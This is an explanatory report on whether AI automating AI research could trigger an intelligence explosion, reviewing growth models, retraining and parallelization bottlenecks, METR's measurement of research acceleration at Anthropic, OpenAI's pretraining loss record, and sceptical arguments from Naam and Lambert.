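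Companies could also shorten training runs. A developer who doubles training efficiency can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Using one more doubling to halve the length of the training run would raise that number to about six, so the acceleration would take only about 20 percent longer.

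Davidson's spreadsheet model of the same process gives a much longer delay. It starts when AI takes over the research, with software improving roughly ten times faster than today. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
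| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two answers differ because the 20 percent figure is based on the assumption that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI fully automates research. In the spreadsheet, training still takes months at that point. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then or developers can do without retraining. Both calculations reach infinity only because they let training runs shrink towards zero, so their projections for the early months are more believable than their end dates.

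Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model. They can give it more reinforcement learning, reduce the compute it needs to run, or rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and splits up its tasks. A new scaffold can be running within seconds, and the first reasoning models showed how much the later stages of training can improve a model. The "no retraining" column is meant for improvements like these.

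But each fast loop improves only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold, without changing the model inside it, to make some gains and then stall. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way around long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. Most likely, quick improvements to the current model will come in the months between larger, slower ones.

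### Work that has to happen in order

Training is only one case of a wider problem. The research equation implies that a company with enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast at any given moment, even if each extra researcher adds less than the last. Philip Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them worked on it. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat those steps several times.

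Adding chips or researchers speeds up AI research only so far, for two reasons. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. The thousandth update to a network starts from the result of the 999th, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one indefinitely. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million of them can all contribute only if they find a million different things worth doing and then combine the results.

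Trammell therefore models useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work in parallel. One example of this technology is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

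Suppose progress is limited by how many researchers can usefully work at once, rather than by the supply of researchers, and that this number rises in proportion to *A*^φ. In the research equation, the growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λφ−β), so it rises as software improves only if φ is above 1/*r*. With *r* at 1.39, each doubling of software quality has to raise the number who can work together by at least 65 percent for growth to accelerate. An *r* above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out.

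Nobody knows what φ is, and it is hard to estimate from past data because companies have usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know and read one another's experiment logs, which might greatly increase how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. To estimate φ, he proposes giving AI groups of increasing size the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much further the larger groups get in a fixed time.

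*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that new insights come strictly one after another, so only faster thinking speeds them up and more copies of an AI researcher don't help. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could still produce a year's worth of insights in less than four days. The claim about copies looks too strong, since separate groups can pursue different ideas and one may get lucky. But the distinction between more researchers and faster ones is useful, and it reappears in the best-known attempt to quantify the whole process.

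### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over AI research in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that hardware stays fixed, that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that software and hardware each produced half of recent AI progress. For how well labour and experimental compute can substitute for each other in research, they use an intermediate elasticity of substitution of 1.

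The simulation begins with a sudden jump in the pace of software progress. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a tenfold jump on average. When the same survey asked about each source of improvement separately, the answers implied a 28-fold jump. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold one. In that model, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easier improvements.

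After the jump, the pace depends on *r*. They adjust the computer vision estimate much as Eth and Davidson did, and also allow for returns getting worse before AI takes over. Their median for *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

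Only half of recent AI progress came from software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from the first version of ChatGPT.

The feedback loop barely affects the one-year figures. The range for the initial jump gives equal probability to each doubling between 2 and 32. If the pace jumped by some amount in that range and then stayed constant for a year, there would be a 60 percent chance that it had jumped at least sixfold, enough for three years of overall progress in one, and a 17 percent chance that it had jumped at least 20-fold, enough for ten years in one. These chances are almost the same as the simulated results, so the runs in which progress later speeds up must roughly cancel out the runs in which it slows down.

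At the median settings, each doubling of software quality takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, compared with 76 percent in the 17-month example. The two cases have similar values of *r*, but *r* determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the exponent in the reduced research equation, which is 1.05 here and was 1.39 in the earlier example. *r* also falls as software nears its limits. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and by then the pace has risen by perhaps a third at most.

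The loop matters much more for short bursts. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 21 percent instead of 40, and fitting ten years into the same period would be impossible. High values of *r* are therefore important for these cases. For the more moderate forecast, the size of the first jump matters most, and the evidence for it is a few small surveys and some rough calculations.

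When Davidson and Houlden added time for retraining, their results hardly changed, but they again assumed that training runs shrink as fast as progress requires. When they let AI take over gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, apparently because that version starts further from the limits of software and with a higher *r*. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the exact numbers.

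### How far is software from its limits?

The simulation needs a limit on how efficient software can become, because no program can make a pocket calculator match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first do all AI research, software could still become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of roughly tenfold a year from software and hardware together.

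One estimate starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain does perhaps 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations to train and is about as able as an expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a human upbringing. Both numbers are uncertain, so the estimated gap ranges from 100 to a million times.

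Then they ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and multiply a list of guesses:

| Why the brain falls short | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| It learns from too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Experts spend little of their time learning what their job needs | 3 to 10 |
| The material they learn from could be better | 3 to 300 |
| Signals are slow, and each connection learns only from its neighbours | 3 to 100 |
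| No one person has all the best genes for intelligence | 3 to 10 |
| Evolution may have missed better learning methods | 3 to 30 |
| People can share what they know only through language | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these come to between about 10^4 and 10^14. They cut the top to 10^10, because some of the gains probably overlap.

The first row has the widest range and is the only one based on a measured law. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model of a given quality takes the least compute to train if it reads about 20 words or word fragments for each of its parameters, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The brain has about 10^14 connections, but if it gets one piece of data a second, it takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, it should get two million times as many. A smaller brain that learned for much longer could then reach the same ability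 with about 30,000 times less computation.

James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate. As Forethought summarises the objection, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would have to learn for a million years. That result is strange enough to suggest that the rule doesn't apply. DeepMind's researchers measured the tradeoff between size and data in one kind of network that learns to predict text. The same tradeoff may not hold for brains, and so small a network may not be able to store what an expert knows. It would also need a million years of useful experience.

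Without the first row, the other rows still multiply to between about 700 and a billion. Including the gap between AI and the brain, the total is 10^5 to 10^15 before any correction for overlap. Tillman's objection therefore leaves room for a large improvement, but it removes the only item based on a measured law, and the rest are guesses. History is little help because Davidson and Houlden found no example of training efficiency improving by much more than 100-fold over any period.

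One cited guess is that a millionfold gain, the low end of the range, might turn 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times faster than people into 30 million that are well beyond any expert and think 120 times faster than people.

The ceiling could also be lower than the brain's flaws suggest. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program, and that a weakness in the system that starts an explosion could make it stall early. Suitable training data may also run out. Today's companies learn from human experts, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that above human level there are no experts left to copy, so AI systems will have to produce better data than any that exists. It argues that this will slow an explosion without stopping it, since reinforcement learning already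 produces some such data.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord warns that even unlimited effective compute might not help much in fields where nobody can reliably grade the results. If so, software could approach its limits on every measure of efficiency while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

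## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI takes over all AI research, which has not happened yet. By 2026, however, AI systems were doing much of the daily work at the companies that build them. AI could do most of the work and still speed up progress only a little, but researchers could start to measure whether those companies were improving their models faster.

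If a researcher spends half of each week writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster, a week's work takes 56 percent of a week, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the code took no time, the gain would be only twofold. Progress speeds up by less if the extra work has to wait for chips to run experiments on.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

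Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

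In a more open-ended test, Claude agents and two human researchers worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people chose the problem and how to score it.

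Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The improvement is informative, but the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the staff had chosen badly.

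### Why a fourfold gain in output is not fourfold progress

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A survey that METR (2026) published in May shows how much the wording of the question matters. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

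Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much coding agents had raised a researcher's output. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, since many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025.

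Even a real fourfold gain in output would make progress less than four times faster if compute for experiments is scarce. Ho and Whitfill's calculation puts two-thirds of the weight on compute, so four times the research labour on the same chips gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times the research effort. If progress rises in proportion to effort, it would be about 1.6 times faster, and an eightfold gain in labour would only double its speed.

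### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure the pace of progress from inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

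METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), a reader who reworked the chart of these scores in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimates the new rate at 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. For comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than the older GPT-4o (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

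The interval covers only statistical error. With other reasonable analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

The unreleased models that METR saw also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The internal models rule this out. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, with scores then rising 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the doubling was a one-time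 jump and need not continue.

Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore hide some of the reasons for METR's conclusion, but not a clear proof of it.

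Anthropic had reached a similar number. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

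### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.7 times faster. That is close to the 1.6 calculated from the staff poll, though two such rough estimates could easily agree by chance.

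After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. In 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. OpenAI's models produced nearly all of that acceleration, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic's doubling may be mostly the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

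Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that three of the four capability measures it had studied sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, so training models to reason can clearly change the trend. METR thinks that something other than AI assistance contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. At Anthropic, however, reasoning training and AI assistance overlap in time. Claude Code launched in February 2025, and the amount of code each engineer added rose more steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. A chart of test scores cannot separate the two effects. METR's interviews and internal data might, but much of what METR learned from them is redacted.

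Compute may also explain part of the doubling, because Anthropic's scores reflect everything that made its models better, including more chips. Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so enormous training runs are an unlikely explanation. But the company could have bought many more chips for experiments, and METR's public numbers don't show how fast that supply grew. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research while hardware is growing, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when hardware is fixed.

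### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in prediction is worth tracking directly because most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge collection of data.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Researchers show the model some text and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

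The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterward.

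Some doubts remain about the measurement. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company admits the sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog expresses doubt about this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the company did not correct for the change, progress around 2024 would look slower than it was, and the later break would look too sharp.

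### Could more compute explain the break?

As a rough calculation, suppose loss falls by about the same amount each time effective compute doubles. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute must then double 7.1 times as often. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would have to start growing about 140-fold (2^7.1) a year. If it had been growing 50% a year, about 18-fold a year would be enough. A company could get an 18-fold gain by, for example, quadrupling its training compute and using methods 4.5 times as efficient.

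The slower starting rate may be closer to the truth. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's null hypothesis is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then made full use of the chips it had bought in the meantime.

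Spreading the recent gains over the stalled years makes the break much smaller. METR's two lines show loss falling by about 0.04 from February 2024 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. The average over the whole period is 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier slope instead of 7.1 times. Even the 2.7 is raised by the stalled years, because they are included in the earlier slope. AI may have helped clear the backlog, but the loss record doesn't show how much. Raschka would like to see the same chart drawn against training compute, which would at least separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

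Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, discovered with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. This suggests that most of AI's contribution to pretraining is still to come.

### What loss leaves out

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't capture the kind of gain that put o3 ahead of GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. But in those years OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems. Kaplan still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

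Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend in 2026 while two indices of capability do not. The note suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the explanation, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining capability seven times as fast.

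### How strong does the loop have to be?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether research that AI has made somewhat faster would lead to still faster research, or whether the effect would fade. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from a slight feedback to fully autonomous growth. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which each gain in capability speeds up the next one enough to keep the rate of progress rising.

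They break the loop into links, estimate each link separately and combine them into an overall strength. The research equation gives a simple version of the same idea. Call the response of one quantity to another the percentage by which it rises when the other rises by 1 percent. Then

loop strength = (response of research labour to software quality) × (response of research effort to labour) × *r*

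and progress keeps accelerating if the result is above 1. The table uses the *r* of 1.39 from the 17-month example. It is an illustration and not the paper's own calibration.

| Situation | Labour's response to software | Effort's response to labour | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists people, and each doubling of software quality adds 30 percent to research labour | 0.38 | 1/3 | 0.18 |
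| AI does all the research, with fixed compute for experiments | 1 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| AI does all the research, and experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves | 1 | 1 (including the cheaper experiments) | 1.39 |

Because the links multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. According to the paper, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The paper calls its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It lists many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and models that are good at algorithms but not at the rest of research. It finds none of this evidence overwhelming, so it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

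### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more confident. Naam (2026) writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is already helping to improve itself, but that on the best current data this feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He argues that impressive increases in the work AI does bring sharply diminishing returns in actual progress, that each year's progress takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies.

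Naam argued in late September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. The November data count against that part of his case. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration either, so the finding is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking.

His estimate of the loop's strength holds up better. A loop far below the threshold can still double the pace of research once, as a company hands more and more tasks to AI. We could conclude that the loop sustains itself only if the pace kept rising while chips and staff grew no faster than before. METR's trend lines cannot show this, because the straight lines fitted to the capability scores and the loss record each assume a constant new rate after the break. At least another year of data would help show whether the rate keeps increasing.

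But Naam's conclusion holds only if the feedback loop stays about as strong as it is today. In the table, its strength is 0.18 when AI assists people, which is within his range, and eight times that in the last row. A gap of 5 to 10 times could therefore close if AI took over all the research and experiments needed less compute as software improved. If experiments kept needing as much compute, full automation would raise the strength only to 0.46, and Naam would be right. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. This assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks as quickly as the earlier ones, but the remaining tasks include choosing research directions, which people still do better than AI.

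### Lambert's friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a more practical objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026. A runaway loop needs AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and no efficiency to be lost along the way. Lambert (2026) expects a lot to be lost. He argues that as a company adds agents and compute, more of the agents' work is redundant, and that as the systems grow more complex, each further improvement gets harder. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential.

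He also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

Some of Anthropic's evidence supports him. The 52-fold speedup is a single measurement on a small model, and the agents' work on supervision did not transfer cleanly to large models. The November loss record also fits his argument. He had warned that a lower loss might not make a model more valuable, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster without a matching change in the trend of the capability indices.

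METR's assessment is harder for him to explain. If friction had absorbed most of the gains from AI, Anthropic's capability scores should not have started rising about twice as fast, unless nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused the change. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

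Progress on the capability index could follow a steeper straight line and still fit Lambert's prediction. But on a scale like that of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a straight line means effective compute is growing exponentially. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would improve by as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 about every nine months.

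## What do growth models predict once chips and the wider economy are included?

Besides improving software, AI systems could design chips, help run factories and invent products for other industries, and the companies that sell those products could spend the income on more machines. A feedback loop too weak to cause a rapid takeoff through software alone might be strong enough once these other routes are added. Economists' models of this combined loop give results that differ by decades, mainly because economists disagree about how much the work AI can't do limits the work it can.

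### Two loops

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In the technological loop, better software gets more AI research out of every chip. Some of that research goes into designing better chips, which run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research.

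The economic loop can work even if nobody improves a design. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of earlier models, start with the simplest case, in which machines can replace workers completely. Output is then

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. With *A* fixed, the machines multiply exponentially. If *A* rises as well, they might double in the first year and triple in the second. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically in almost any standard model, while automating research alone might not.

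Scarce land and raw materials would slow this down less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 percent. If the share is 5 percent, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and machines do all the work, the economy settles at 20 percent growth a year. With the same improvement in technology, growth is about 1.5 percent when machines earn a third of income and the rest goes to inputs that don't accumulate. Growth of 20 percent would be extraordinary, but it is exponential, so output would not become infinite in a finite time.

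### When the loops add up to an explosion

Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for growth to become explosive, meaning faster than exponential. A simple version follows from the research equation. The supply of AI labour depends on the quality of the software, the quality of the chips and the number of chips. Suppose this supply rises by 1 percent, and AI does a share *f* of the tasks in some kind of research. If the tasks substitute for one another moderately well (an elasticity of 1), research effort rises by *f* percent. If researchers also don't duplicate each other's work, the technology eventually improves by *f*/β percent, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. These gains all increase the supply of AI labour again, so they can be added together. Growth accelerates if they come to more than the original 1 percent:

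*f*₁/β₁ + *f*₂/β₂ + *f*₃/β₃ + *f*₄ > 1

The first three terms cover research on software, chips and the wider economy, and the last covers ordinary production. If AI does a share *f*₄ of production tasks, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by *f*₄ percent. Companies that invest a constant share of output will then eventually own *f*₄ percent more chips.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the wider economy. With these values, each doubling in how good software is takes about twice as much research as the one before. For chips, each doubling takes only 15 percent more, close to what the transistor record implies, and for the wider economy it takes more than eight times as much.

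| Tasks that AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| All software research | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research | 0.20/0.2 = 1.00 |
| 17% of software and chip research | 0.17/1 + 0.17/0.2 = 1.02 |
| 14% of all research and production | 0.14/1 + 0.14/0.2 + 0.14/3.1 + 0.14 = 1.03 |

Davidson and colleagues put the last threshold slightly lower, at 13 percent of tasks everywhere. But fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold, so a small change in β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. This is consistent with the conflicting estimates of *r*, which equals 1/β here.

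Chips account for most of the sum in the last two rows. If ideas for better chips became harder to find more quickly than in the past, with β at 0.5 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do half of chip research if it did no software research, or a third of both. Engineers have spent decades shrinking transistors, and nobody knows whether the next improvements will be as easy to find.

What counts as a task also matters. Chip researchers need laboratories, materials and test production as well as ideas. If thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, as Forethought assumes for illustration, AI would have to do a third of the thinking to supply 20 percent of all inputs.

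The low threshold for chips is also suspicious because chip designers have relied on software for decades. If computers already did a fifth of the work of chip research, and tasks substituted for one another this easily, growth should have started to explode without modern AI. Either computers did less than a fifth of the work, or the remaining human tasks slowed overall progress, which the formula does not allow for.

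### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers the same question for three loops, assuming AI has fully automated each one. In the software loop, AI writes better software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

| Loop or combination | Forethought's probability that progress accelerates |
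|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

These probabilities are judgements rather than model outputs, and they come from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They also don't account for regulation or any other human decision to slow down.

Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of *r*, which is equivalent to setting every share in the formula above to 100 percent. For software, *r* is around 1 or slightly higher. For chip technology, Forethought starts from an estimate of 5 and cuts it to 3 because only part of the input is human thought. It then doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow smarter models, and reduces it to 4 because the easy discoveries are running out. In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice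 as many robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes *r* above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

A 65 percent chance of acceleration is surprisingly low if *r* is really about 4. Forethought must think there is a fair chance that the estimate is badly wrong, and it partly defers to experts who say that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would be over 82 percent. Forethought puts it at 75 percent because it thinks both loops could fail for the same reason, such as extra intelligence turning out to be of little use in research.

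### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the equations reach infinity within six years. The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. With these shares, the sum is

1/1 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05/3.1 + 0.05 ≈ 1.32

Software brings the sum to the threshold, and chips supply about four-fifths of the amount above it, so the result is weak evidence for a takeoff on existing computers. It suggests that if a software feedback loop is already close to accelerating, a modest contribution from hardware is enough to make it accelerate.

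The six years begin with the automation of software research, which has not happened, so the simulation doesn't predict a singularity by 2032. The explosion condition can't supply a date either, because it compares gains with one another and contains no unit of time. For example, suppose the supply of AI labour *X* starts at 1 and follows

d*X*/d*t* = *cX*^1.3

*X* becomes infinite after 1/(0.3*c*) years. If AI labour initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year, *c* is 1 and this takes 3.3 years. If it initially grows at 10 percent a year, this takes 33 years. Growth is explosive in both cases. A chip design adds to AI labour only after manufacturers have made the chips, but the condition for explosive growth is the same whether that takes a month or five years.

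### A chain with one infinitely strong link

So far the tasks have substituted for one another fairly easily, which makes an explosion much more likely. With an elasticity below 1, the slower tasks set a ceiling, as a fixed stock of chips did for researchers. Suppose a company's output depends equally on two tasks, designing and building, which both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean,

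2/(1/design + 1/building)

A tenfold increase in design then raises output by 82 percent, and a thousandfold increase almost doubles it. Design alone can't more than double output, so to grow further the company has to speed up building as well.

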